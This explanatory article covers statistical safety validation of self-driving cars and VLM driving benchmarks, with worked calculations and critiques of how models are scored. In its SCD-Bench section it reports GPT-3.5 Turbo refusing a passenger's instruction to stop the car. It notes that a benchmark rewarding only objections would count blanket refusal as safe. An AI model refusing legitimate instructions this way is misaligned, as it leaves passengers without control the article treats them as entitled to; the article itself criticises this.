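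The third edition of ISO 26262 is expected to include more specific rules for machine learning. *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a preview by the testing company UL Solutions, expected the edition to adapt the software part to machine learning, add guidance on training data, and be published in 2027. By July 2026, the consultancy Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) gave the publication date as the second quarter of 2028. It still listed the validation of machine learning, including training data and drift in neural networks, among the gaps for the committees to close.

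## How much driving a failure-rate claim needs

Under ISO 21448, a developer chooses an acceptable accident rate and can then calculate how many hours of test driving are needed to demonstrate it. Rates as low as those of fatal crashes require more driving than any test fleet can do before a car goes on sale.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of *r* per hour and its failures are independent of each other. The probability that it drives *t* hours without failing is

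*P*(no failure) = *e*^(−*rt*)

The tester wants *t* to be long enough that a car with failure rate *r* would seldom get through by luck. If "seldom" means 5% of the time, then *e*^(−*rt*) = 0.05, which gives

*t* = −ln(0.05)/*r* ≈ 3/*r*

Under the rule of three, 3/*r* hours of driving without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a car's failure rate is below *r* per hour. The rule also works for counts, so showing that a model hits a pedestrian behind a van in fewer than one in a hundred simulator runs takes about 300 runs without a collision.

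The 95% confidence level means that a car whose failure rate is at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe, because that also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, show that an annex to ISO 21448 uses the same formula in its emergency braking example, but with much lower confidence. They give the confidence as 67%, but they also say that raising it to 99% would take 4.6 times as much driving, which fits a confidence of about 63%. At 63%, the required driving is only 1/*r*, and a system whose failure rate is exactly *r* would pass 37% of the time.

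A clean record is also hard for a good car to achieve. If the limit is one failure in 20,000 hours, the test takes 60,000 hours. A car that fails half as often as the limit allows, once in 40,000 hours, would complete the test without a failure only 22% of the time. After a failure, the tester can't keep driving until the average looks acceptable, because this would give a bad car extra chances to pass. Betschinske and colleagues explain that under this kind of test, the car has failed and a new test must begin. A tester who decides in advance to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/*r* hours, or 95,000 instead of 60,000.

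### From 60,000 hours to 275 million miles

*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, a guide to collecting safety evidence by NVIDIA's Topan, Anand and colleagues, gives several example targets. One covers intersection collisions that could cause serious injury, for "L2++", an industry label for advanced Level 2 features. It allows one traffic conflict per 20,000 hours, counting only conflicts that people could not generally control. For fatalities, the guide takes the human rate of one every 10⁶ to 10⁷ hours, depending on the region, and applies a rough safety factor of ten. The table shows how much driving the rule of three requires for these targets, and how long 1,000 cars driving 20 hours a day would take to complete it.

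| Target | Clean hours needed | Time for 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| One false emergency braking at high speed in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 1.5 days |
| One serious conflict in 20,000 hours | 60,000 | 3 days |
| One fatality in 10⁷ hours | 3 × 10⁷ | 1,500 days |
| One fatality in 10⁸ hours | 3 × 10⁸ | 41 years |

The first two targets are easy for a large fleet and feasible for a smaller one. The fatality targets are infeasible because, as NVIDIA's guide acknowledges, no pre-production fleet can drive that much. The guide presents all these figures as illustrations, so a carmaker would still have to justify its own.

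*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, gives the best-known version of this calculation for driverless cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. The report treats each mile as an independent trial, so the confidence *C* after *n* miles without a fatality is *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, where *R* is the probability of driving one mile without a fatality. For 95% confidence that the cars' fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers, *n* is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

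That figure is a lower bound, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. Estimating a fatality rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would require 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles and about 500 years. For less serious events, the same rule requires far less driving, only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

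Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove safety before release by test driving. This still holds for fatalities. They also point out that a single number makes their comparison with human drivers look more stable than it is, since the human fatality rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 and many crashes go unreported.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes a constant failure rate. According to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), this assumption may hold when the vehicle does not change and its operating conditions are statistically constant. Few real fleets meet either condition.

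The test routes may differ from the roads that customers use. Suppose a car fails only in cities, once in every 5,000 hours of city driving. If the test fleet spends a tenth of its time in cities, it will average one failure in 50,000 hours, which is within a limit of one in 20,000. Customers who spend half their time in cities will average one in 10,000, which is twice the limit. More hours on the same routes would only make the tester more confident, wrongly, that the car meets the limit for these customers. Topan and colleagues therefore require the driving data to match the expected distribution of customers' driving. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) also warns that driving in autumn and winter doesn't automatically represent driving in spring and summer.

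Miles driven before a software update may not show how safe the updated software is. Waymo's robotaxis passed 200 million miles without a human driver in February 2026, so a commercial fleet can now cover distances comparable to RAND's, but the software changed during those miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) analyses Waymo crash reports from June 2025 to April 2026, a period that covers about 116 million miles and three software versions. If the miles were split equally, each version drove fewer than 40 million. Combining the miles assumes that all three versions were about equally safe.

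Discarding all earlier miles after every update would be too strict, since most updates probably leave most behaviour unchanged. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* offers a compromise based on conservative Bayesian inference, which calculates the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs. If the assessor has good reason to believe that conditions after a change are no worse than before, the earlier evidence can reduce how much new driving is needed. That belief is easier to defend for a new map or a different season than for a retrained foundation model.

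Failures can also come in clusters. A temporary road layout might confuse every car that passes it for a week, or an update might introduce the same fault across the fleet overnight. If failures arrive ten at a time at the same average rate *r*, the clusters arrive at a rate of only *r*/10, so the chance of seeing no failure in 3/*r* hours is *e*^(−0.3), or 74% instead of 5%. The tester would need ten times as much driving to bring that chance back down to 5%. Clustering is likely when a whole fleet runs one network, because every car is prone to the same errors. It also occurs within a single drive. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, note that one decision by a car's software may depend on the previous one, which makes independence an approximation at best.

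Testers need to know what kind of failure occurred. A safety monitor can brake for nothing or fail to brake for a pedestrian, and testers can't tell the two apart if the log records both only as "failure". Salako and Muhammad found that such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

### Splitting a rare failure in two

Betschinske and colleagues rated ten ways to reduce test driving and found that none could fully replace it. Among the most useful is a method from ISO 21448 that splits the rate of a failure into two factors:

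rate of failure = rate of triggering events × probability of failure per event

In the van example, the collision rate is how often someone steps out multiplied by the chance that the car then hits them. The tester can estimate how often people step out from recordings made by other cars in the same ODD, and the chance of a hit from repeated trials. Suppose the recordings show, with 97.5% confidence, that someone steps out at most once in 1,000 hours. To limit such collisions to one in 20,000 hours, the tester must then show that the car hits at most one in 20 of these pedestrians. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 74 trials without a collision, and the combined claim then has at least 95% confidence. A limit of one collision in 10⁷ hours would require about 37,000 such trials, which is only practical in simulation.

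This method suits driving models that change often, because a software update mainly affects the second factor. But the trials must contain the same mix of children, adults, darkness and rain as the road. The result also covers only one kind of collision, and the tester must already know about the triggering event. ISO 21448 also requires developers to search for unknown triggers, which have no recorded rate to multiply.

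### Importance sampling

A simulator can make dangerous events more common than they are on the road. Importance sampling is the standard way to correct for this afterwards. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a situation *x* on real roads and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated crash probability after *n* runs is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) × *P*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

where *I* is 1 if run *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio *P*/*q* is the weight of the run. A crash in a situation that the tester has made 100 times more common counts for a hundredth of a crash.

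Suppose that a pedestrian steps out in one of every 10,000 passes of a parked van, and that the car hits one in 50 of them. The true crash probability is two in a million per pass. In ordinary traffic, the tester would need 500,000 passes on average to see a single crash. In the simulator, the tester makes someone step out in half of all passes, so the weight of each of these runs is 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 10,000 runs, 5,000 pedestrians step out and the car hits about 100 of them. The unweighted crash rate is 1%, which is absurdly high, but the weighted estimate is

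100 × 0.0002/10,000 = 0.000002

This is the right answer. Ordinary driving would have needed about 50 million passes to produce as many crashes and the same precision.

The method fails if the test leaves out a situation in which the car would crash. If the simulator never generates a child on a scooter, crashes with such children contribute nothing to the estimate, however many runs the tester adds. The tester must also know *P*. If people step out twice as often as assumed, the estimate is half what it should be. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes the choice of *q* as the critical part of the method, and this choice becomes harder as more features can vary.

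In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres at selected moments. They trained only on dangerous moments because most moments in traffic pose no danger. On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 runs, compared with 1.58 of every 10 million in natural traffic. After the researchers weighted the results to correct for the added danger, the two estimates agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 91,000 runs on average with the new method, compared with 190 million in natural traffic.

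The team then put a real car on two test tracks and fed it simulated traffic. The crash-rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. However, one variant of the training method underestimated the crash rate. Its simulated traffic caused more and more crashes during training, which looked like progress, but it had presumably concentrated on some kinds of crash and neglected others. A tester without the 190 million ordinary runs for comparison might not have noticed the error.

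Feng and colleagues varied only the surrounding vehicles and the road geometry, for which traffic recordings provide realistic probabilities. A VLA responds to camera images, and nobody can specify the probability of a particular image of a wet street at dusk. The tester can still weight the events in a scene, such as a person stepping out, but has to assume that everything else appears in the simulator as often as it does in real driving.

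### Control variates

Simulation can also make a small amount of real driving more informative. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, a paper from NVIDIA, use a statistical technique known as control variates. The tester takes *n* real drives, measures something in each (*F*), and measures the same thing in a simulation of the same drive (*G*). The tester also simulates *k* further drives, with results *G*′. The estimate of the real average is

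*μ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ(*F*ᵢ − *βG*ᵢ) + (1/*k*) Σ*βG*′ⱼ

where *β* sets the strength of the correction. For example, *F* might be the closest distance to another vehicle. If the simulations of the real drives show larger gaps than the further simulations do, the real drives probably took place in unusually light traffic, and the formula lowers the estimate. With the best *β*, the variance is

Var(*μ̂*) = (Var(*F*)/*n*) × (1 − *ρ*²*k*/(*k* + *n*))

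The reduction in variance depends on *ρ*, the correlation between real and simulated results. With unlimited simulation, it is 81% when *ρ* is 0.9 but only 25% when *ρ* is 0.5.

The measured savings varied just as widely. For real cars at intersections, the closest distance had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 real drives plus 781 simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real drives. Across two kinds of road and two measures, the variance fell by between 69.5% and 82.9%. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues used less demanding open-loop tests to predict the results of closed-loop simulation. This saved 51% of the closed-loop runs in one example, or 58% with a small network trained to improve the prediction. On a four-legged robot, where the correlation was only 0.07, the basic method saved almost nothing.

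These results are for averages, such as the typical distance to the next car, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that averages may not capture rare dangers. This limitation is severe for crash rates, because if none of the 138 real drives ends in a crash, *F* is zero every time and there is no variation for the simulated results to explain. The tester then has to use the rule of three again. The technique also assumes that real and simulated drives are random samples from the same traffic, but developers often collect interesting or dangerous scenes on purpose.

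### Near misses

The remaining option is to count something more common than crashes. Researchers often use time to collision, the number of seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their speed and direction. When a pedestrian appears 8 metres ahead of a car doing 40 km/h, the time to collision is about 0.7 seconds. NVIDIA's target of one conflict in 20,000 hours relies on the same idea, since a conflict need not end in a collision. But its guide is inconsistent, because the analysis software it describes for this target counts collisions above a certain severity, which could give a much lower number than counting conflicts.

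Researchers use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses. They fit a curve to the most extreme observations and extend it to the point of collision. In a simplified example, a fleet records 1,000 encounters within 1.5 seconds of a collision, 100 within 1 second and 10 within half a second. If the last half-second also cuts the number to a tenth, the fleet should expect one crash. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews recent work of this kind, including a study that used self-driving cars' sensor data to estimate crash risk on six road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

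Extrapolating from near misses to crashes assumes that crashes are the most extreme outcomes of the process that produces near misses. According to *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), some researchers see a crash as a conflict in which nobody took evasive action, while others see conflicts and crashes as separate kinds of event. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that near misses are reliable for ranking dangers but not for estimating absolute risk, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely and the relationship between near misses and crashes changes with the setting and the chosen threshold. It also calls the assumptions behind the extrapolation hard to verify.

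The objection is especially serious for a car driven by a neural network. Suppose the network brakes promptly for every pedestrian it detects but fails to detect one in 10,000. Its record would show few near misses, and the crash rate extrapolated from them would be close to zero. But the pedestrians it hit would be the ones it failed to detect, and near misses with the others can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

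## Offline tests: questions about images and scores on recorded drives

If a driving network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, the error will seldom show up on the road, so testers also look for errors in recordings. In an offline test, they show the model recorded images and compare its output with an answer prepared in advance. They may ask a VLM questions about a street scene or score the trajectory that a model plans on a recorded drive. Neither kind of test requires a car or an interactive simulator. *Bench2ADVLM* (2025), which proposes a closed-loop alternative, says that driving VLMs are mostly evaluated with such open-loop tests.

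### How a question benchmark is built

Test builders usually start with images from a public driving dataset, such as nuScenes or BDD100K, in which people have already marked the cars and pedestrians. They then write questions and record the right answers. A typical question gives the coordinates of an object and asks whether it is going ahead, turning left or turning right. Other questions ask what will happen next or what the ego vehicle should do.

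Multiple-choice answers are easy to grade, but a benchmark can reward guessing if one answer is correct too often. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in DriveLM, a widely used set of questions about nuScenes images. For questions about the ego vehicle's own behaviour, "going ahead" was the right answer 78.6% of the time, so a program that always gave this answer would get that score without using the images. Xie and colleagues rebalanced the answers for their own benchmark, DriveBench, which has 20,498 questions on 19,200 images.

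They also removed confusing cases, including some in which one object hides another. This makes the average result easier to interpret, but it excludes scenes such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van.

VLADBench makes guessing harder by offering between four and ten similar options on most questions. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Tian and colleagues selected 5,000 difficult scenes from 12 datasets and wrote 12,000 questions covering 29 tasks. Of the existing models they tested, Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, with 61.03 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 58.92.

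These scores overstate how often the models answer correctly. In most tasks, a model gets 20 points for answering in the required format, and the other 80 depend on accuracy. Random guessing in the right format would score between 28 and 40 points. If Qwen2.5-VL-72B always followed the format, its score of 61 corresponds to correct answers on only about half of the questions.

Some of the tasks are directly relevant to the van, such as judging whether a pedestrian is about to cross. On the questions about intentions, GPT-4o scored 47.79, while Qwen-VL, an older model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.23. Training on driving data didn't reliably improve overall scores. Dolphins, a model fine-tuned for driving, came first at judging whether a vehicle was about to cut in but scored only 34.97 on the whole benchmark.

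### Grading by another language model

Open questions, such as "What should the driver do here, and why?", have no list of options. Older metrics such as ROUGE count the words that an answer shares with a reference answer. By this measure, "the car should stop" and "the car should not stop" are nearly identical, so many benchmark builders now use a language model to grade answers.

*AUTOTRUST* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4o to rate both the reference answer and the tested model's answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The final score is the model's rating divided by the reference's, so an answer rated 6 against a reference rated 8 gets 75%. The criteria give no extra weight to errors that could kill someone, so a fluent, detailed answer that overlooks a pedestrian might still score fairly well.

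AutoTrust has more than 18,000 questions on over 10,000 scenes and covers factual accuracy, safety, robustness, privacy and fairness. Hua and colleagues tested six models and found that two general ones, GPT-4o-mini and LLaVA-v1.6, were more trustworthy overall than four fine-tuned for driving. They suspect that better language skills helped the general models with the GPT-4o grader, though these models also did better on multiple-choice and yes/no questions, which don't need that grader. Two more justified objections to the comparison are that the driving models were often small (one had only 738 million parameters) and that GPT-4o wrote some of the questions.

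DriveBench scores depend heavily on how answers are graded. People chose the right option in 93.3% of the perception questions, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4o, but the grading model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, gave the people only 47.67 points out of 100. In an earlier version of their paper, Xie and colleagues explain that the rubric rewards written explanations, and the human participants had only picked an option. They also found that DriveLM's fine-tuned model scored very well on ROUGE but fell behind GPT-4o under the language-model grader. Its training had mostly taught it the format of the expected answers.

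A grader is more dependable when it only has to sort answers into a few clear categories. *Evaluation of Safety Cognition Capability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label each response "safe", "weakly safe" or "unsafe", and its labels agreed with those of human engineers in 99.74% of cases. GPT-4o was one of the 12 models tested, so it graded its own answers. The high agreement makes this less worrying, though it doesn't show that the definition of "safe" is a good one.

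The SCD-Bench benchmark consists of 5,043 questions about 824 images. Some instructions refer to things that don't exist, such as a white car to follow when there is none. Others ask for something dangerous or describe the scene incorrectly. A response counts as safe only if the model rejects the instruction or description, or asks for clarification where the instruction is unclear. GPT-4o responded safely in 83.21% of cases, compared with 53.52% for the best open model, InternVL2-8B, and 0.13% for the small Qwen2-VL-2B. Even GPT-4o accepted 57.40% of the instructions that referred to a missing or ambiguous object.

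As the SCD-Bench paper describes these tasks, they contain only instructions and descriptions that a model should question. A model could therefore get a perfect score by objecting to everything and asking what the passenger meant. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal to stop the car in the Talk2Drive experiment would be scored as caution. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem in their hazard analysis of SimLingo by including instructions that the car should obey, and SCD-Bench would be more useful if it included them too.

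SCD-Bench also presents ethical dilemmas, such as a brake failure at a red light, and rewards models for choosing consistently. Option A stands for egoism, B for altruism and C for utilitarianism. Phi-3.5-Vision chose egoism every time and received the top score for stability, but a model that habitually answered "A" would get the same result without having any ethical preference.

### Right answers without an image

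A simple way to check whether a model uses an image is to remove the image. Xie and colleagues tested 12 VLMs under 17 conditions: normal images, 15 kinds of corruption such as fog, darkness or a broken camera, and completely black images that left only the question text. The table shows six of the models' accuracy on the perception questions. Each question had three options, so random guessing would give about 33%.

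| Model | Normal image | Black image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% |

The images did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions. The text gives clues to the answers, since an object near the centre of the front camera is probably a vehicle going ahead. Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy fell sharply with black images, which is a better sign because its normal score must have depended on the images. Its accuracy with black images is below chance, presumably because it often did not select an option.

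The same table has results for questions about the ego vehicle's behaviour, but these are less informative. GPT-4o scored only 25.5% with the normal image, and chance is 25% with four options, so its score had little room to fall when the image was removed.

When Xie and colleagues corrupted the images, human accuracy fell sharply, but most VLMs' accuracy barely changed. The results with black images suggest that some of the VLMs had not been relying on the images, so a high robustness score may not mean that a model copes well with fog.

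Mentioning the darkness in the question lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 13 percentage points, and several other models also got worse when the question referred to the image's corruption. Their answers more often expressed uncertainty, for instance by explaining that the image didn't show how the object was moving. The benchmark counts such an answer as wrong, but in a car it could be useful because it gives the system a reason to slow down.

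### A closer look at six open models

In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) went further than DriveBench by also varying the weather and the wording. They put 26,788 yes/no questions about 520 images to six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Some of the images showed bad weather and others showed junctions. They phrased the questions from the driver's point of view, for example "Should the driver turn on the headlights?" rather than "Is it raining?"

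A program derived the reference answers to these questions from existing labels in the datasets, such as the weather, the state of the traffic lights and the position of each object. This makes the test easy to reproduce, but the program's rules can give a wrong answer in some scenes.

The researchers asked each question with the original image and with a blank image. They also converted 24 clear daytime scenes into foggy, rainy and snowy ones, and rewrote each question as two paraphrases and one negation. The table gives their results for the weather questions.

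| Model | Accuracy | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no | Answers changed by new weather | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 13.4% | 36.6% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 39.3% | 48.6% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 28.1% | 43.2% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 32.6% | 44.2% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 27.9% | 52.2% |
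| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 34.2% | 73.4% |

#### Yes and no

A benchmark that reported only overall accuracy (the first column) would miss important differences between these models. PaliGemma and SmolVLM have the same overall accuracy, but they would behave very differently in a car. SmolVLM tends to answer "no", so it misses more than half of the cases in which the driver should act or watch out for something. PaliGemma's errors are evenly balanced between misses and false alarms. Moondream tends to answer "yes" and would raise many false alarms.

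The paper doesn't compare the models with a program that always answers "no", but its figures imply that such a program would have been right on about 54% of the weather questions, only slightly below Moondream's 60.1%. On the separate nuScenes questions about spatial relations and planning, "no" was right roughly three quarters of the time, so the program would have matched or beaten five of the six models. Only Qwen2.5-VL, with 78.8%, did clearly better.

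#### Changing the weather

If a model bases its answers on the image, some answers should change when a clear street becomes foggy. Across the six models, an average of 29.2% of answers changed. Moondream's answers changed the least often, which fits its tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the weather.

However, a high rate isn't necessarily good. The measure counts every change, including changes from right to wrong and changes to answers that should stay the same in any weather. A model that answered by coin flip would change half of its answers and rank as the most sensitive. The altered images add some doubt too, because the researchers made the snow with an image generator, which may have changed more than the weather.

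All six models scored higher at night than on clear days. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest that the models rely on a link between darkness and "yes" answers, since drivers need headlights and lower speeds at night. This explains Moondream's scores well (80.2% at night and 36.6% in clear weather), but not those of SmolVLM, which tends to answer "no" and still scored ten points higher at night. There were only 17 night images, so the particular scenes may also have affected the scores.

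#### Rewording the question

The models answered 78.5% to 87.1% of the paraphrased weather questions consistently. They did much worse on negated questions, where only Qwen2.5-VL was clearly better than chance. A model that ignored the word "not" would get a negated question right whenever it had got the original wrong. Moondream would score 39.9% this way, close to the 36.6% in the table. LLaVA-OV would score 21.7%, so its answers took at least some of the negations into account.

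A driving model rarely has to answer a negated yes/no question, but passengers do give negated instructions. If the model misses the "don't" in "Don't pull out yet", the car could pull out when it is dangerous to do so.

#### Seeing a hazard and judging it

At junctions, the models were much better at recognising things than at judging danger. PaliGemma answered 78.3% of the perception questions correctly but only 38.1% of those about hazards. Qwen2.5-VL did best on questions about what the driver should do, with 71.0%, but scored only 56.6% on hazards, where InternVL3 scored 80.9%. Scores far below 50% on yes/no questions may partly reflect a difference between the program's rules for what counts as a hazard and what the models label as one. The weakness is still important in the van scene, because a model may recognise the parked van without treating it as a reason to slow down.

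The results on the nuScenes questions support the same conclusion. No model got more than 62.3% of the planning questions right, and five of the six models were better at saying where objects were than at using that information to plan.

#### What the blank images add

Gangisetty and colleagues describe the models' accuracy without images as strong, but their results tables contain only answers given with images, so the figures from DriveBench are better evidence on this point. Their paper does provide useful examples. When models were asked to explain their answers, the explanations for wrong answers often included invented details such as wet roads or blocked sightlines. Some models still gave confident driving advice without an image.

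None of the six models was built for driving, and the researchers gave them no extra training, so the results can't be transferred directly to a system like Alpamayo. They do show that testers of any model should score "yes" and "no" answers separately, compare the model's score with that of the best constant answer, and repeat the test without the image.

### Does better perception lead to better decisions?

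*Drive-P2D* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark formerly called AutoDriDM, tests the step from seeing to deciding more directly. Its 6,650 questions cover single objects, the whole scene and the driving decision. Two experienced drivers labelled each item, and a third person settled disagreements. GPT-4.1 had the highest average score, 64.84. It recognised weather and light in 92.54% of cases, spotted special circumstances such as roadworks in 46.44%, and chose the best action in 56.95%.

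Tang and colleagues then correlated each model's scores on the different tasks. Most correlations lay between −0.2 and 0.2, so scores on the perception questions predicted scores on the decisions poorly. Some of this is expected, because the right action often doesn't depend on the weather. But a developer can't use a good perception score as a substitute for testing decisions.

The test also included 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. If a model gets 57% of single scenes right and its errors are independent, it should get both scenes of a pair right about 32% of the time (0.57²). Nearly all models got fewer pairs right than this calculation predicts. One likely reason is that a model gives the same answer to both scenes because they look alike, even though a small detail, such as a pedestrian's shoulder beside a van, calls for a different action in one of them.

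Drive-P2D scores a model on its final choice, not on a language model's judgment of its answer. A separate small model labels the errors in the tested model's reasoning. These labels matched the reference labels exactly in only 65.36% of test cases, which is good enough to find common kinds of error across thousands of answers, but not to judge a single answer.

### Damaged images and harder roads

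Most question benchmarks use clear images of orderly streets. *Impromptu VLA* (Chi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 80,000 video clips of unusual and poorly structured road scenes from eight public datasets. Zheng and colleagues built a test from samples of this data. They combined six camera views with information about the vehicle's state and applied twenty disturbances to each scene, covering light, weather, sensor faults and blocked views. Seven open VLMs answered multiple-choice and free-text questions.

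Their scoring gives more weight to planning questions, based on a ranking by experts. This is more sensible than a plain average, in which misjudging the weather counts as much as choosing to accelerate towards a pedestrian. But the weights reflect the experts' opinions, and a different panel's weights might change how the models rank.

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) also measures calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The models tested include Alpamayo 1.5. Calibration matters because a car can respond to a drop in the model's confidence in fog, for example by slowing down, but it gets no such warning if the confidence stays high.

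The published scores on the question benchmarks above are for models from 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little from them about the best models of late 2026. A more lasting limitation is that these benchmarks measure how well a model answers questions, not how well it drives, so testers also score the trajectories the model plans.

### Distance from the recorded driver

The simplest trajectory score is displacement error, the distance between where the model planned to be and where the recorded driver actually was. The average displacement error over *T* points in time is

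ADE = (1/*T*) Σ ‖*p̂*ₜ − *p*ₜ‖

where *p̂*ₜ is the planned position at time *t* and *p*ₜ the recorded one. Final displacement error uses only the last point. Both are easy to compute and need no human judgement.

Researchers calculate even this simple measure in incompatible ways. Li and colleagues trained a small VLM on driving data and scored its trajectories on nuScenes with two common methods. One averages the errors at all points up to one, two and three seconds, and the other takes the error exactly at those times. The same trajectories had an average error of 0.64 m by the first method and 1.23 m by the second. A reader who compared figures from two papers without checking the method could easily mistake this gap for a big difference in driving.

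The more serious problem is that most driving is uneventful. If the recorded driver passes the van at a steady 40 km/h, a program that ignores the cameras and continues at the current speed has an error of zero. If a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 7 m/s², the same program's position is wrong by 3.5 m after one second and 24.5 m after three. Its average error at one, two and three seconds is about 14 m, and it would probably have killed the pedestrian. But if only one scene in 1,000 is like this, it adds just 1.4 cm to the benchmark average.

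In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on the nuScenes dataset, using the car's past positions, speed, acceleration and navigation command but no camera images. Its average displacement error was about 20% lower than that of systems with cameras, although those systems had fewer collisions. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024) reported that about 74% of nuScenes consists of driving straight ahead. A model can therefore score well using its "ego status", information about its own motion, much as a VLM can by always answering "going ahead".

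Displacement error also treats all directions alike, so a plan that passes half a metre further from a pedestrian than the recorded driver did scores the same as one that passes half a metre closer. Many benchmarks therefore add a collision rate, but this can depend on very few collisions. In Li and colleagues' results, two versions of the model had no collisions within the first second and the others had a rate of at most 0.13%, which is one collision in a validation set of about 800 scenes.

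Testers now check for the ego-status shortcut by disturbing or removing the images. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (2026) removes the images from a model trained on Impromptu VLA, leaving it only the car's own state and history. *Lost in Fog* (2026) runs Alpamayo-R1 on 1,996 recorded scenes under eight kinds of sensor disturbance and compares both its written reasons and its trajectories. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) covers different kinds of corruption with 64,559 trajectory predictions per evaluation. More targeted edits, such as changing one hazard or one sentence of a model's reasoning, belong to intervention experiments.

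### NAVSIM

NAVSIM, which Dauner and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the distance from the recorded driver with rules about good driving. It also concentrates on scenes in which simple extrapolation fails. The model sees the recorded sensor data once and plans a trajectory. A simple vehicle model then follows the plan for four seconds, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The result is the PDM score, or PDMS:

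PDMS = *NC* × *DAC* × (5*EP* + 5*TTC* + 2*C*)/12

*NC* is 1 if the car causes no collision, ½ if it hits a static object, and 0 if it is at fault for hitting a vehicle or person. *DAC* is 1 if the car stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. *EP* is the car's progress along the route, as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve. *TTC* is 1 if the time to collision never gets too short, and *C* is 1 if the ride is comfortable. Benchmarks usually multiply the result by 100.

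Suppose a pedestrian steps out in the recording. A car that slows smoothly and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 × 0.8 + 5 + 2)/12, or 92 out of 100. If it brakes uncomfortably hard, it loses the two comfort points and scores 75. If it hits the pedestrian, it scores zero, however well it did otherwise. This scoring method is a clear improvement over displacement error.

But if nobody steps out, a car that passes the van at 40 km/h can get 100 points. A car that slows to 30 km/h covers three quarters of the distance and gets (5 × 0.75 + 5 + 2)/12, or 90 points. The score therefore penalises slowing down, which would save a hidden pedestrian, because the danger does not appear in the recording.

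An average PDMS is also hard to interpret as a measure of safety, because a model could average 91 points by driving a little too slowly everywhere, or by driving perfectly in 91% of scenes and crashing in the other 9%. Testers therefore need the collision and drivable-area results separately.

In the original NAVSIM results, a network that received only the ego status scored 65.6, and the recorded human drivers scored 94.8. In November 2026, *GWMDriveVLA* reported a score of 91.27 for its model DriveBase+, the highest among the methods it compared and 0.36 points above ReCogDrive-8B, another VLA. Across five kinds of image corruption, DriveBase+'s score fell by an average of 0.48 points.

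DriveBase+ probably uses its cameras despite such a small loss, since it scored 26 points above the ego-status network. The loss was probably small because the corruptions left enough of the scene visible. An average can also hide differences that matter far more than 0.36 points. In two of the paper's example scenes, ReCogDrive-8B planned a collision when the images were blurred and DriveBase+ did not.

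### Pseudo-simulation and human ratings

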